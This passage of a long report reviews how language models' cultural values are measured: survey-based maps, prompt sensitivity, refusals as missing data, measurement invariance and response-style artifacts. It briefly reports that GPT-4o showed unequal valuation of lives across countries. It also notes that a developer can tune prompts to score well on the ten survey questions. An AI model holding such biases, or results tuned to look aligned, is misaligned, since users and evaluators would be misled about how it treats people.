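The researchers first standardised each person's answers by subtracting the average answer to the question and dividing by the standard deviation, which measures how widely answers spread around the average. Without this step, a question with a 10-point scale would outweigh one with a 4-point scale. For example, if answers about the importance of God had an average of 7 and a standard deviation of 3 (invented figures), an answer of 4 would get a standardised score of −1.

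The next step, principal component analysis, reduces the ten scores to two. This works because the answers are correlated. People who think abortion is justifiable tend to think the same of homosexuality, so one number can capture much of both answers. The first principal component, PC1, is the weighted sum of the ten scores that varies most from person to person. The second, PC2, is the weighted sum that varies most among those uncorrelated with PC1. Tao and colleagues rotated the two axes so that each question would count heavily towards one and little towards the other, which makes the axes easier to name. They then averaged people's scores within each country. The two components account for 39% of the variation in the answers, so the map leaves out most of the differences between respondents.

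To add a model, they standardised its answers with the human averages and standard deviations, applied the human weights, and rescaled the result to the published map:

x = 1.81 · PC1 + 0.38

y = 1.61 · PC2 − 0.01

They did this for ten wordings of the opening sentence and averaged the positions. A model with PC1 = 1.5 and PC2 = 0.3 would land at x = 3.10 and y = 0.47, well towards self-expression and slightly towards the secular end. The cultural distance from a country is the length of the straight line between the two points:

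d = √[(x₁ − x₂)² + (y₁ − y₂)²]

For example, suppose one invented country is at (2.50, 0.90) and another is at (−0.90, −0.70). The model is √(0.60² + 0.43²) = 0.74 from the first and √(4.00² + 1.17²) = 4.17 from the second. Nearly all of the second distance comes from the survival axis. The distance alone does not show this, so testers should report the coordinates as well.

*Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment* (Nguyen and Ahmad, 2026) averages the answers within each of 88 countries, then standardises those averages rather than the individual answers. Country averages vary less than individual answers, so the same answer from a model gets a more extreme score. Coordinates from the two methods are therefore not interchangeable, even though both use the constants 1.81 and 1.61.

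### What changes when the prompt names a country

Tao and colleagues tested five OpenAI models, from GPT-3 (2020) to GPT-4o (May 2024). All five scored on the self-expression side, nearest to English-speaking and Protestant European countries. GPT-4o was a distance of 0.20 from Finland and 4.10 from Jordan. The models differed more on the traditional–secular axis, with no trend over time.

The pattern also holds for newer models from other companies. Nguyen and Ahmad tested twelve, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and several small Chinese models. The ten they could place on the map all fell in the self-expressive half, although exact positions varied a good deal with the tone of the prompt. They could not place the other two because those models refused some questions. One of these, AceGPT, which its developers had trained further on Arabic text, refused the question about national pride.

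These positions are odd because the prompt asked the models to answer as an average human being. A model that gave the survey's average answer to every question would land at (0.38, −0.01), far from Finland. The models may have ignored the instruction and given their usual answers, or they may have followed it and misjudged what the average person thinks, and either could produce the same coordinates. In the first case, the result would measure whether a model's own answers match a population's, and in the second, whether it can predict them.

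Naming a country makes this more clearly a test of prediction. Tao and colleagues changed the opening of the prompt to describe someone born and living in a particular country, such as Thailand, and repeated the ten questions for 107 countries. Eren, Michalak and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Programming for Cultural Bias and Alignment of Large Language Models*, did much the same with five open models from late 2024 and 2025. The table gives the average distance between model and country.

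| Model | Tested by | No country named | Country named |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | Tao and colleagues | 2.39 | 2.11 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | Tao and colleagues | 3.35 | 2.83 |
| GPT-4 | Tao and colleagues | 2.69 | 1.65 |
| GPT-4-turbo | Tao and colleagues | 2.71 | 1.77 |
| GPT-4o | Tao and colleagues | 2.42 | 1.57 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Eren and colleagues | 2.22 | 0.97 |
| Llama 4 | Eren and colleagues | 2.82 | 2.01 |
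| Gemma 3 27B | Eren and colleagues | 3.09 | 2.01 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | Eren and colleagues | 2.79 | 1.69 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | Eren and colleagues | 3.15 | 1.78 |

Asking the models to answer as someone from a particular country reduced every average distance between their answers and those of people there, but it increased the distance for some countries. For GPT-4o, the distance from Jordan shrank from 4.10 to 0.36, while the distance from Finland grew from 0.20 to 2.43. Naming the country failed to help for 29% of countries with GPT-4o and 19% with GPT-4-turbo. A company therefore can't tell from the average alone whether naming the country helps in the market where it sells.

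Eren and colleagues also used software to search for the prompt that produced the smallest distances, tuning it on four-fifths of the countries and testing it on the rest. The best prompt produced smaller distances than the hand-written one for four of the five models, and reduced Llama 4's distance from 2.01 to 0.82. This is useful to anyone who wants a model to imitate survey respondents, but it also shows that a developer can improve the score by tuning for the ten questions directly. Eren and colleagues warn that a smaller distance need not mean more appropriate behaviour in open conversation.

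### A country near the average

A model's answers can also have a low distance from a country's human scores just because that country lies near the middle of the scales. Sukiennik and colleagues put Hofstede's 24 questions to ten models, all from 2024 or earlier, including GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5, DeepSeek-V2.5 and GLM-4. They told each model to answer as an average person from each of 20 countries, in each of 20 languages, three times. The models' answers for all 20 countries clustered near the middle of almost every dimension, whereas the human scores were spread widely.

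Under these conditions, India had the smallest error, simply because Indians' scores are close to the average of all the countries. To correct for this, Sukiennik and colleagues calculated a deviation ratio:

deviation ratio = (country's average distance from the global average) / (model's average error for that country)

The numerator is also the error from guessing the global average every time, so a ratio above 1 means the model did better than this guess, and a ratio below 1 means it did worse. Sukiennik and colleagues use the ratio to rank countries, but comparing it with 1 is more informative. The United States scored 1.99 and Germany 1.13, while Japan, India and Spain were barely above 1. The other fifteen countries were below 1, including Indonesia at 0.76 and Bangladesh, the lowest, at 0.59.

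Newer models may well do better, but testers should still calculate how close a constant guess would have come before reporting that a model is close to a population. This check takes almost no effort and works with any instrument.

### Speaking the language

Companies often adapt a model to a country by training it in the local language, but several studies suggest that this mostly does not give the model the country's values. *LLMs and Cultural Values* (2025) tests ten models in eleven languages on 63 questions from Hofstede's module and the World Values Survey. Naming a culture in the prompt brought answers closer to that culture's than translating the prompt did, and doing both worked no better than naming the culture in English. Whatever the prompt, the answers stayed closest to the values of the Netherlands, Germany, the United States and Japan.

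Rystrøm and colleagues asked whether models that are better at a language are also better aligned with its speakers. They had each model imagine surveying, for example, ten random people on a topic and write down the replies, because direct questions tend to make models agree with whatever the question proposes. A second model labelled each reply as for or against. The alignment score was the correlation, across topics, between the share of replies in favour and the share in favour in the World Values Survey. They prompted the models in English, Danish, Dutch and Portuguese, without naming a country.

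Among Google's Gemma models, better language skills went with better alignment in all four languages. Among OpenAI's, from GPT-3.5-turbo to GPT-4o, this was true only in English, and in Dutch the relation was negative. These trends are weak evidence because each family had only three models. The alignment scores themselves are more informative, and even the best were only about 0.4, where 1 would be perfect agreement. When they wrote in Dutch, five of the six models were closer to American opinion than to Dutch opinion. In Portuguese, none were closer to American opinion than to that of Portugal and Brazil.

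A company's home country also seems to matter little. Sukiennik and colleagues found that Chinese models, like American ones, were closer to the United States than to China. In *AI models as cultural beings*, Tan, Han and colleagues (2026) found different cultural leanings in ChatGPT and the Chinese ErnieBot, but comparing two products cannot separate the effect of the country from that of the company.

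*Fluent but Foreign* (Agarwal, Shukla and colleagues, 2026) compared six models built in India specifically for Indian users with six global models, including GPT-4o and several small open ones. When the prompt named no country, the United States was closer to India on the cultural map than any of the Indian models was.

They then took 94 questions from the Pew Research Center's international surveys on which Indians and Americans disagree. For each question they compared the model's spread of answers with the spread in each country, using a similarity score, Sim, that is 1 for identical spreads and 0 for spreads with no answer in common. The lean towards India is

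lean = [Sim(model, India) − Sim(model, US)] / [1 − Sim(India, US)]

which runs from −1, fully American, to +1, fully Indian. Dividing by the gap between the two publics keeps questions on which they differ widely from dominating the average. No model leaned significantly towards India. Sarvam-M, the Indian model that had come nearest to India on the map, leaned 22% of the way towards the United States.

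One question was whether military rule would be a good way to govern the country. Among Indians, 30% said "very good" and 17% "very bad", while 63% of Americans said "very bad". Sarvam-M gave "very bad" a probability of 98%, which was further from Indian opinion than Americans' answers were and didn't reflect how divided Indians are. Many people would be glad that a chatbot doesn't favour military rule, but a researcher who used Sarvam-M to estimate Indian opinion would have been badly misled.

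Agarwal and colleagues also tested knowledge and etiquette, comparing some Indian models with the global models they were built from. Sarvam-M answered 79% of 46 questions about Indian culture correctly, while Mistral 3.1, the model it was built from, answered 81%. On 29 questions about Indian etiquette that named only the country, Mistral 3.1 scored 61% and Sarvam-M scored 35%, close to the 33% expected from guessing. Training on Indian languages had apparently made the model lose knowledge it already had. Agarwal and colleagues suspect the cause was the training material, much of which was translated from English.

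### A test with 115 writers

None of these scores measures what happens when people use the models, so Agarwal and colleagues recruited 115 Indians online to write four short texts each. Three were about a favourite food, a festival and a public figure, and the fourth was an e-mail asking a boss for leave. 24 participants wrote unaided, 36 had suggestions from GPT-4o, 29 had suggestions from Sarvam-M, and 26 had suggestions from a version of Sarvam-M that was told in its instructions that the user was Indian.

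Agarwal and colleagues measured how similar each assisted text was to the unaided ones, using software that turns texts into lists of numbers and compares them. The average similarity was 0.559 with GPT-4o, 0.575 with Sarvam-M and 0.578 with the instructed version. The Indian model's advantage is statistically detectable but very small. For foods and public figures, 92% of Sarvam-M's first suggestions were not Indian, such as pizza, sushi and Oprah Winfrey. It suggested a barbecue, a Fourth of July custom, to a participant writing about India's Independence Day.

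Telling Sarvam-M that the user was Indian made all of its first suggestions Indian, but the descriptions still read like a travel brochure, with "spices that tell a story". A test that counted Indian foods would have given the instructed version a perfect score. It took people who know India to see that the prose was wrong, so here the study relies on insider judgement, though from the researchers rather than the participants. The similarity score has a related weakness. It compares each text with those of a few dozen strangers and cannot show whether the writers felt that the result was theirs.

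### Choosing between ready-made answers

Most of these tests ask a model to rate something or to estimate what others think. *CCD-Bench* (Rahman and Salam, 2026) instead made models choose between pieces of advice. It contains 2,182 dilemmas about family, work, education and other parts of life, each with ten possible answers. Each answer fits the values of one GLOBE cluster without naming it. Rahman and Salam balanced the order of the answers so that no cluster gained from coming first. The 17 models, mostly from 2024 and 2025, had to pick one answer and explain why.

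A model with no leaning would choose each cluster's answer 10% of the time. On average, the models chose the Nordic answer 20.2% of the time. All 17 chose it more often than any other, at rates from 16.1% for Cohere's Command R to 30.6% for Claude Sonnet 4. Germanic Europe came second with 12.4% and Sub-Saharan Africa third with 11.5%. The Middle East and North Africa got 5.8% and Eastern Europe 5.6%. The Nordic answer was also the most common choice in all seven areas of life.

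Such agreement between rival companies' models is striking, but the label "Nordic" should be read with caution. Another language model, OpenAI's o3, wrote the answers from descriptions of the clusters' GLOBE scores. Six reviewers checked that each answer would seem reasonable within its cluster, but the paper does not say where they came from. The procedure did not require a Swede or a Finn to recognise the Nordic answer. The models' explanations also fit the label poorly. They cited gender egalitarianism in only 5.7% of cases and most often cited loyalty to family and close groups, on which Nordic societies score low in GLOBE's descriptions of actual practice. These figures cover all the choices, not only the Nordic ones, so they are not conclusive. The experiment does establish that the models prefer egalitarian, consensus-seeking advice to advice that respects rank.

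It is less clear what a good result would be. The prompts did not say where the person with the dilemma lived. A model that spread its choices evenly over ten clusters would be no more help to an Indonesian than one that always gave Nordic advice. Rahman and Salam would like models to set out several options and the values behind each, but a model gets no credit for this on a test that allows only one choice.

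### The case for universal scales

With universal scales, a company can tell which group its model fits worst. If Minangkabau villagers rate the model's advice by their own standards and Moroccan villagers by theirs, the company gets two useful reports but can't tell which group the model serves less well. On a common scale, GPT-4o's default answers were twenty times as far from Jordan as from Finland. The company can also repeat the measurement on the next version of the model. These comparisons are valid only if the questions measure the same thing in each country.

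The best surveys also reach people whom a tester would not think to invite. The World Values Survey draws national samples and weights them to correct for over- or under-represented groups. A panel of urban, English-speaking annotators might all have called military rule a terrible idea, and the tester would not have learned that three in ten Indians told Pew it would be very good. This argument applies less to Hofstede's scores, which began with the staff of one company, or to GLOBE's, which come from managers.

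Insiders are also not in a position to see some patterns. Each participant in the Indian writing study saw only the suggestions on one screen, and only a count across many essays showed that nearly all the foods were foreign. No Indonesian could have noticed that the models' imaginary Indonesians were almost the same people as their imaginary Turks. But these tests reveal hidden patterns only in the models' answers. Finding hidden patterns in a population's behavior requires observing that behavior, because values surveys record what people say about themselves and would have missed what happened to the calves of Harris's farmers.

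Finally, no developer, government or village council can adjust the standard to suit a particular model, because interviewers collected the survey answers for other purposes. Anyone can repeat the calculation, as the teams led by Nguyen, Eren and Agarwal did with Tao and colleagues' method. This matters most when a developer sells a model as the voice of a nation. A panel that the developer selects and pays has reasons to be lenient, and critics at home may struggle to dispute a claim about their own culture without an independent figure.

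Pike's objection to scholars' categories still applies, because the ten questions cover abortion and petitions but not land or obligations to kin, and rerunning the calculation will not fix that. But the choice of questions is at least public, so critics can point out what is missing and propose better questions. Agarwal and colleagues, who used national surveys more than anyone else discussed here, still want testers to pair the surveys with workshops in which local people say what the surveys missed.

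## Checking whether a comparative score can be trusted

Tao and colleagues' map places GPT-4o close to Finland and far from Jordan. The Indonesian company's testers can rely on a result like this only if the survey questions measure the same thing among Finns and Jordanians, the model gives similar answers when the wording changes, and those answers mean the same thing from a model as from a person. They should check the survey on people first, because a model's consistent answers are of no use on a scale that doesn't work for humans.

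### Whether the scale works for people

A scale has *measurement equivalence*, also called measurement invariance, if it measures the same thing in the same units in every group researchers compare. Psychologists distinguish several levels of it.

*Construct equivalence* means that the concept being measured has the same meaning in each group. Filial piety is a standard example of a concept that lacks this equivalence. To many Americans, being a good son or daughter means loving and respecting one's parents. In Chinese tradition it also means obeying them, supporting them in old age, continuing the family line and tending the ancestors' graves. A questionnaire based on the narrower idea would leave out much of what Chinese respondents understand by filial piety, while one based on the wider idea would ask Americans about duties they do not connect with being a good child. No statistical correction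 can make the two groups' scores comparable, because the scores measure different things.

The other two levels concern how a shared construct turns into answers. Researchers usually assume that

x = τ + λθ + ε

where x is a person's answer, θ is the person's position on the trait, λ is how much the answer rises when the trait rises by one unit, τ is the answer that someone with a trait of zero would give, and ε is everything else. *Metric equivalence* means that λ is the same in each group. *Scalar equivalence* means that τ is the same as well.

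Suppose λ is 1 in two countries, but τ is 2 in the first and 3 in the second, where people think it polite to choose higher numbers. A person with a trait of 4 will then answer 6 in the first country and 7 in the second. Researchers can still compare rich and poor people within either country, because the extra point cancels out. But if they compare the countries' averages, they will report a difference in values that does not exist. The cultural map compares national averages, so it needs scalar equivalence.

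To test for it, researchers usually fit the equation to each country separately, then force the λs to be equal, then the τs, and check at each step whether the equation fits the answers much worse. José Alemán and Dwayne Woods ran such tests on the World Values Survey in 2016 and concluded that the values behind the map are not comparable across the full range of countries. Rudnev (2016), in *Is measurement invariance just a nonsense?*, recalls that he and Hermann Dülmer had tried something similar, but the countries differed so much that his models never reached a solution. Boris Sokolov tested an index of emancipative values that Welzel had built from the same survey. According to Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues (2026), in *GYROval*, he found that only the part on personal choices, such as abortion, was equivalent across countries.

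Christian Welzel, who drew the map with Inglehart, thinks such tests are too strict. In a reply on Rudnev's blog, *Christian Welzel addresses my criticism* (2016), he objected to treating "internal coherence", or how well the answers fit together, as the main mark of quality. He argued that a score's "external linkages", its connections with the things it should be related to, matter more. Welzel, Brunkert and colleagues developed this into a general case against the tests in *Non-invariance?* (2021).

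The tests assume that a hidden value causes the answers, so that people who hold it will lean the same way on all its questions. But Welzel and his colleagues treat the score as a sum of parts, more like a cost-of-living index, which includes both rent and bread even if their prices do not rise together. *Against the Mainstream* (2023), by Welzel and two co-authors, argues that the tests also fail for an arithmetical reason whenever groups with very different averages answer on a scale with fixed ends. For example, if nearly everyone in a country answers 1 out of 10 on whether homosexuality is justifiable, the answers hardly vary and so can hardly correlate with anything, even though everybody understood the question.

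Meuleman, Żółtak and colleagues (2023), in *Why Measurement Invariance is Important in Comparative Research*, reject the sum-of-parts view and find errors in the statistics. They add that a researcher who checks national scores against a measure such as national wealth has already assumed that the scores are comparable. If people in richer countries used the top of every scale more freely, the scores would rise with wealth whether or not values did. A separate commentary, *Evidence of Validity Does not Rule out Systematic Bias* (2023), agrees with Welzel that the usual test can mislead when the data break its assumptions. But it argues, using simulations and World Values Survey data, that a score can have all the expected correlations and still be biased.

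Meuleman and colleagues make the stronger logical argument. Still, a failed test does not prove a particular comparison wrong, and few people would doubt that Finns are on average more accepting of homosexuality than Jordanians.

Even if Welzel's defence holds for people, it does not carry over to language models. Decades of research connect national scores with other facts about the nations, but the connections found so far for models are weak. Didenko and colleagues cite work by Shen and colleagues in which the values measured in models correlated at only about 0.1 to 0.3 with the same models' ratings of related actions. In a study by Kovač and colleagues, the correlation with behaviour in a donation task was below 0.3. A tester who claims that a model's position on the map matters for its advice would have to show this separately. Publishing the distance on each question also helps readers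 see whether a gap between the model and Indonesia comes from one item that Indonesians may read differently.

### When people do not follow the theory

As a shortcut, testers sometimes compare a model with the predictions of a cultural theory instead of with data from people. Borah, Jin and Mihalcea (2025) show why this is risky in *The Curious Case of Curiosity across Human Cultures and LLMs*. They collected questions that people in 18 countries had posted on Yahoo! Answers under 16 topics, and had six models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, write questions as if they were from those countries. They then used a program that counts words by category to check both sets of questions against seven predictions from the literature. One prediction, from Hofstede, is that questions from Western countries should show more individualism and those from Asia and Latin America more collectivism.

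The human questions clearly supported only two of the seven predictions. Of Hofstede's four, they matched the one about indulgence, but the results on individualism, uncertainty avoidance and long-term orientation were mixed. They did not match Edward Hall's prediction that Asians and Latin Americans would ask less directly than Westerners. But Llama 3 8B, a small open model from 2024, matched the prediction about individualism. If the testers had used Hofstede's predictions as the answer key, they would have given the model credit for a pattern that people did not clearly show.

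This is weak evidence against Hofstede. Counting words is a crude way to measure individualism, and Borah and colleagues used Google Translate for the questions that were not in English, which can erase the differences in tone that Hall's theory is about. They suggest two other explanations, that people behave less conventionally on an anonymous website and that cultures have changed since the theories were written. The study cannot determine which explanation is correct, but whichever it is, the human data are a better standard than the prediction.

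The models also did best where people conformed to stereotype. Borah and colleagues asked the models to rank the 16 topics by how much they would interest people in each country, then compared these rankings with the number of questions people had asked about each topic. The correlation was only 0.17 for the best model, again Llama 3 8B, and −0.29 for GPT-4o. Agreement was closest for countries such as Argentina and Brazil, where people did ask a lot about family and entertainment. The correlation was negative for Britain, where people asked more about the arts than about politics.

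### Whether the model's answers are stable

Nguyen and Ahmad placed their models on the map partly to find out how much of a model's position is noise. They put the map's ten questions to each of the twelve models under 30 different opening instructions, which combined ten identities, such as "a typical person" and "a world citizen", with three tones. The standard tone was neutral, the friendly one invited the model to share its honest thoughts, and the combative one told it to be direct and decisive. They also repeated one of the neutral prompts ten times with different random seeds, the numbers that determine the random choices in a model's output.

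For each model and question, they then calculated a noise-to-signal ratio:

NSR = (σ_seed + σ_prompt) / σ_culture

σ_seed is the standard deviation of the answers to the repeated prompt, and σ_prompt is the standard deviation across the 30 wordings. σ_culture is the standard deviation of the models' average answers to that question. When the ratio is above 1, the noise in one model's answers is larger than the typical difference between models.

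After refusals, 117 of the 120 pairs of model and question were usable. The ratio was above 1 for 49 pairs, or 42%, and above 2 for 14. It was highest, at 5.56, for AceGPT on abortion. More capable models were not always steadier. GPT-4o's ratio was above 1 on six of the ten questions, compared with two for the smaller GPT-4o-mini, one for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and none for Qwen2.5 3B, a very small open model. Nguyen and Ahmad recommend leaving out any question on which a model's ratio is above 1. But different models would then lose different questions, and their positions on the map would no longer be comparable.

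The 42% depends on how the two kinds of noise are combined. Take a question with a σ_seed of 0.4, a σ_prompt of 1.2 and a σ_culture of 1.5. The formula adds the two noise standard deviations and gives (0.4 + 1.2)/1.5 = 1.07, so the question fails. If the two sources of noise are independent, however, their variances add, and the ratio is √(0.4² + 1.2²)/1.5 = 0.84, so the question passes.

Nguyen and Ahmad chose simple addition because it gives an upper limit on the noise. Overstating the noise pushes more pairs above a ratio of 1, which makes that finding easier to reach, although they call it strict. Applying the other formula to their published figures leaves 37 of the 117 pairs (32%) above 1. Addition also counts some noise twice for the two OpenAI models, because chance already affected their answers to the 30 wordings. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the noise is understated because Anthropic's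 interface has no seed setting, so σ_seed was zero by design.

The name σ_culture is also misleading, because the quantity is the spread between twelve models, not between human cultures. A tester who swapped some of the twelve for near-copies of the others would shrink the spread and raise every model's ratio, though no model had become less stable. To tell whether a model is closer to Finland or Jordan, a tester must compare the noise with the spread between countries. If the national averages in the example had a standard deviation of 2.5, the same noise would give a ratio of 0.64 by addition and 0.51 by the other formula. The 42% therefore measures how often these models are hard to tell apart with this test, not how often a tester using it would mistake one country for another.

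A low ratio does not guarantee steady answers either. The question about homosexuality had one of the lowest typical ratios, largely because several models always answered 10. Yet Claude Sonnet 4.6 changed its first answer to that question in 25 of the 29 other wordings. Most of these changes were probably small, since the standard deviation was only 1.23 on a ten-point scale. Nguyen and Ahmad call them "sign flips", which makes them sound like reversals.

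Their evidence on tone is easier to interpret because it is measured in the map's units. Changing only the tone moved Mistral 7B by up to 2.41 units, which is about the average distance between GPT-4o and a country in Tao and colleagues' study. This was the largest shift, and Qwen2.5 3B moved by no more than 0.11. On average, both the friendly and the combative tone moved the models further towards self-expression and secular values. A company that tests its chatbot in one tone and deploys it with instructions to use another may therefore report a position that doesn't match the deployed chatbot's. Testers should choose the wordings before they see any results, and publish the spread of positions along with the average.

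### Refusals are missing data

Two models were missing from Nguyen and Ahmad's map. AceGPT would not answer the question about national pride, and Llama 3.1 8B refused the questions about homosexuality and abortion under all 30 instructions. A carelessly written script could record such a model as perfectly stable because there are no answers to compare. Nguyen and Ahmad rightly left these pairs of model and question out of their totals.

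Filling in a missing answer with an invented one can distort the comparison. Nguyen and Ahmad assigned AceGPT the middle of the scale for national pride. The model then landed near East Asian and Eastern European countries, with no Arab country nearby, but part of that position came from the invented answer. They also tried to avoid a refusal by asking about "the role of God" instead of how important God is. The reworded question became the noisiest of the ten, with a median ratio of 1.45. When they went back to the survey's own wording, the median fell to 0.95.

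The effect of refusals depends on which questions a model refuses. In Didenko and colleagues' test of twenty models, 1.8% of the English answers were unusable, mostly because they were blank or garbled, and filling them in with the most common answer barely changed the results. Llama's refusals, however, removed two of the questions on which countries differ most. Developers train models to be careful with such topics, so a map based only on the questions a model will answer is likely to hide the largest differences.

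Testers should report the refusal rate for each question as a separate result, since distance on the map can't show whether people would prefer a refusal. Many Indonesians, for example, might prefer a chatbot that declines to say whether abortion is justifiable.

### Whether scales keep their meaning in models

Even if a model's answers are perfectly steady, they might not mean what the same answers would mean from a person. When a Finn gives self-expressive answers to several questions, researchers infer a general outlook, because people who give one such answer tend to give others. *Randomness, Not Representation*, by Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell, tests whether the same inference works for five models from 2024 and early 2025, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash.

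In the first test, the models answered 180 questions from GlobalOpinionQA, and only the format changed. The options appeared in reverse order, or the models had to give the full text of an answer instead of its number. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average shift was often larger than 0.114, the standard deviation between the 15 countries in the data, including Indonesia. Comparing the shift with the spread between countries is more useful than comparing it with the spread between models, because it shows directly that a change of format can matter as much as a typical difference between countries.

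The models were also unstable when they made decisions. Khan and colleagues had GPT-4o rewrite job applicants' cover letters in contrasting styles, such as individualist and collectivist, and asked the five models which letter they preferred. Telling the models to give reasons before their rating moved the preference between long-term and short-term orientation by 0.77 on a scale from −1 to 1. The same change moved the preference on power distance by only 0.015, so a tester who tested only that dimension would have concluded that asking for reasons makes no difference. The models' preferences also changed depending on whether they played a hiring manager, a job applicant or a career coach. Khan and colleagues regard the change of role as trivial, but a coach and a manager can reasonably want different things from a letter.

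The second experiment tested whether a match on a few of Hofstede's dimensions predicts a match on the rest. Khan and colleagues grouped 65 countries by all six dimensions, then by every smaller combination, and compared the groupings. Groupings based on only one or two dimensions agreed with the full grouping little better than chance. This was true of both the human scores and the answers that models gave in the role of those countries, so the problem is not specific to models. Hofstede's dimensions are supposed to measure different things, so a country's individualism should not be expected to predict its attitude to uncertainty. For the same reason, a match on individualism is not enough to show that a chatbot "matches Indonesian culture".

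Finally, Khan and colleagues told the models to answer as people from particular countries. With a hand-written prompt, the models' answers were on average 6.14 times as far from the human answers as the countries were from one another. With a prompt that software had tuned on half the questions, the ratio fell to 1.94. They conclude that another country's population is a better stand-in for a nation than a model is. Some of the gap may come from the comparison itself. National averages lie close together because individual differences cancel out, so a real Brazilian could also be further from the Brazilian average than the Mexican average is. Because changing the prompt made such a large difference, one poor result is weak evidence of what a model can do.

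Khan and colleagues' last example is a finding by Mazeika and colleagues that GPT-4o values lives in some countries more than in others. When Khan's team offered the model only four options, each favouring one country, they too found unequal preferences. When they added "no preference" as a fifth, GPT-4o chose it every time. This does not prove that the model has no leaning, since a neutral option can hide one. But testers should run both versions before they treat the result as one of the model's values. The same applies to Rahman and Salam's dilemmas, in which the models had to choose one of ten answers.

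### Close averages, different people

A model can match a country's average answer to every question and still combine answers in a way that nobody who lives there does. For example, people who want religion to play a larger part in public life are also more likely to think that mothers of small children should stay at home. If a model's answers to these two questions are unrelated or perfectly correlated, comparing averages will not reveal the mismatch.

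In *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions*, Libovický (2026) put 143 questions from the World Values Survey to four small open models many times, treating each run as one respondent. He calculated how strongly the answers to each pair of questions correlated across the runs, and did the same for the real respondents in each country. He then reduced the difference between the two tables of correlations to a single number, the *self-correlation distance*. Between human populations, this distance ranged from 0.64 to 0.95.

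A Mistral model that reasoned before answering, and whose answers Libovický sampled at random, came closest to the American averages. Its mean squared difference from them was 0.022, within the range between Western countries. But its self-correlation distance was 1.62, much larger than the distance between any two of the populations. Its answers were correlated too strongly with one another, as though everyone in the imaginary country belonged to one of a few parties. This is a serious fault for a researcher who wants to replace survey respondents with a model, because most research is about who holds which views, not only the average. It matters less to a company whose chatbot answers one customer at a time.

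Libovický's choice of method also changed the averages a great deal. When he had the same model reason first but always take the most probable next word, its squared difference from the American averages rose from 0.022 to 0.188. The difference between Germany and Iran is 0.069. The same model can therefore look almost American or farther from the American averages than Germany is from Iran, depending on a setting that many studies do not report. He advises letting models reason first, sampling dozens of answers and using several measures. However, treating runs as people has a weakness. He asked all the questions in each run in one conversation, so the model's earlier answers were visible to it and may have influenced later ones, which could explain some of the excess correlation.

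### Reverse-worded questions

Survey designers have long known that some people agree with almost anything. To catch them, they word some questions in reverse. An anxious person should agree with "I worry about things" and disagree with "I keep my cool", so anyone who agrees with both is responding to something other than the content. Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, applied this check to 56 models. They describe an answer as

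x = m + k(θ − m) + b + ε

where m is the middle of the scale, θ is the trait, k is +1 for a normal question and −1 for a reversed one, b is a habit of choosing high or low numbers, and ε is noise. On a scale from 1 to 5, a person with an anxiety of 4 and no such habit answers 4 to the first question and 2 to the second. A model with an anxiety of 3 and a habit of +1 answers 4 to both. A test made up only of questions like the first would give the two the same score.

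If traits explain most of the differences between respondents, those who score high on the normal questions should score low on the reversed ones. Among 20,993 people who had taken a 300-item personality test, the correlations were between −0.69 and −0.82. Among the models, they were between +0.61 and +0.81. If ρ is the correlation, the share of the differences that comes from a habit of choosing high or low numbers is (1 + ρ)/2, or 9% to 16% for people and 81% to 90% for models. Some models tended to choose high numbers and others low ones, so a general tendency to agree does not explain the result. The ten commercial models, which included versions of Claude and GPT-5.4, had weaker habits than the open models but still differed from people.

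These percentages describe differences between models, not the make-up of any one answer. If all 56 models had almost the same personality, even a slight habit would account for most of the remaining differences between them. But the models also clustered around the middle of each trait, where answers fall when content has little effect on them.

The habit also makes models' answers look more reliable than they are. Across 29 personality and risk instruments, the fewer reversed questions an instrument had, the more consistent the models' answers looked (a correlation of −0.95). Cronbach's alpha, the usual index of reliability, was 0.85 to 0.96 on tests with almost no reversed questions, which a psychologist would call excellent, but it fell to around zero or below on balanced tests.

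Meyer and colleagues did not test cultural values, so how much this affects the map is unknown. Testers can look for signs of it in the answers. A model that tends to pick high numbers would rate homosexuality and abortion as justifiable and God as very important in its life, a combination that is rare among people. Hofstede's formula offers some protection because it subtracts one answer from another, so a habit that raises both by the same amount cancels out.

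GYROval shows how the problem can arise in a test made for models. Didenko and colleagues wrote 224 short scenarios based on the map's two dimensions, each with two defensible options, and gave them to twenty models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. They varied the topic and the model's role, and repeated the test with eleven of the models in Russian and at a different level of randomness. The scores shifted a lot. Models chose the secular or emancipative option 80% of the time when judging someone else's behaviour, but 57% of the time when acting on a user's behalf. The models' ranking was more stable, especially at the top and bottom, though some in the middle moved 9 to 14 places between roles.

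That stability could come from the order of the answer options. Among the 141 items for which an automatic check could identify the secular or emancipative option, that option came second in 129, and the order was the same in every run. A model that tends to pick the second option would therefore look progressive in every role and in both languages. Didenko and colleagues disclose this imbalance and say that a pilot study found no substantial effect of order, but they have no record of its size. They plan to run the test again with the options swapped. They also point out that Meyer and colleagues' check does not fit these items, which involve choosing between two reasonable actions rather than agreeing or disagreeing with a statement.

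### Which faults insiders' questions would share

If the company drops the worldwide survey and asks Minangkabau villagers to write the questions, it avoids two problems of etic tests. It no longer has to establish equivalence between nations, because it isn't comparing the villagers with Finns, and it no longer has to assume that a model's answers fall along dimensions that Hofstede or Inglehart found in people. But the equivalence problem returns as soon as the company compares the chatbot's score in West Sumatra with its score in Java, or villagers' ratings with those of city dwellers, since one group may simply rate more generously.

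A test written by insiders would still be affected by faults in how the model answers. If villagers write multiple-choice questions and usually put the best answer second, a model that favours second options will seem to understand them very well. Chance, wording and refusals can also distort an insider's test as easily as a survey. The remedies for both are to swap the options, ask in several wordings, repeat each question and count the refusals. Open questions avoid the problem of option order but not the others.

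Insiders can, however, judge which changes in a chatbot's answers are noise, something the etic studies have to assume. Nguyen and Ahmad treat every change of answer between a friendly and a combative prompt as noise, which is fair for a question about the importance of God. But a Minangkabau elder asked about the family land might properly answer a polite nephew differently from a stranger who demands to know. Villagers could say which differences between the chatbot's replies to the two are good manners and which are not, such as telling the nephew that the land passes to the daughters and the stranger that it passes to the sons.

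## Having insiders write the questions

A company that wants to know whether its chatbot can advise Minangkabau families needs questions that fit West Sumatra. It can translate an existing benchmark's questions and answers, fill in the place name in template questions and have Minangkabau people answer them, or let Minangkabau people decide what to ask.

| Method | Main cost | What testers can compare | What it misses |
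|---|---|---|---|
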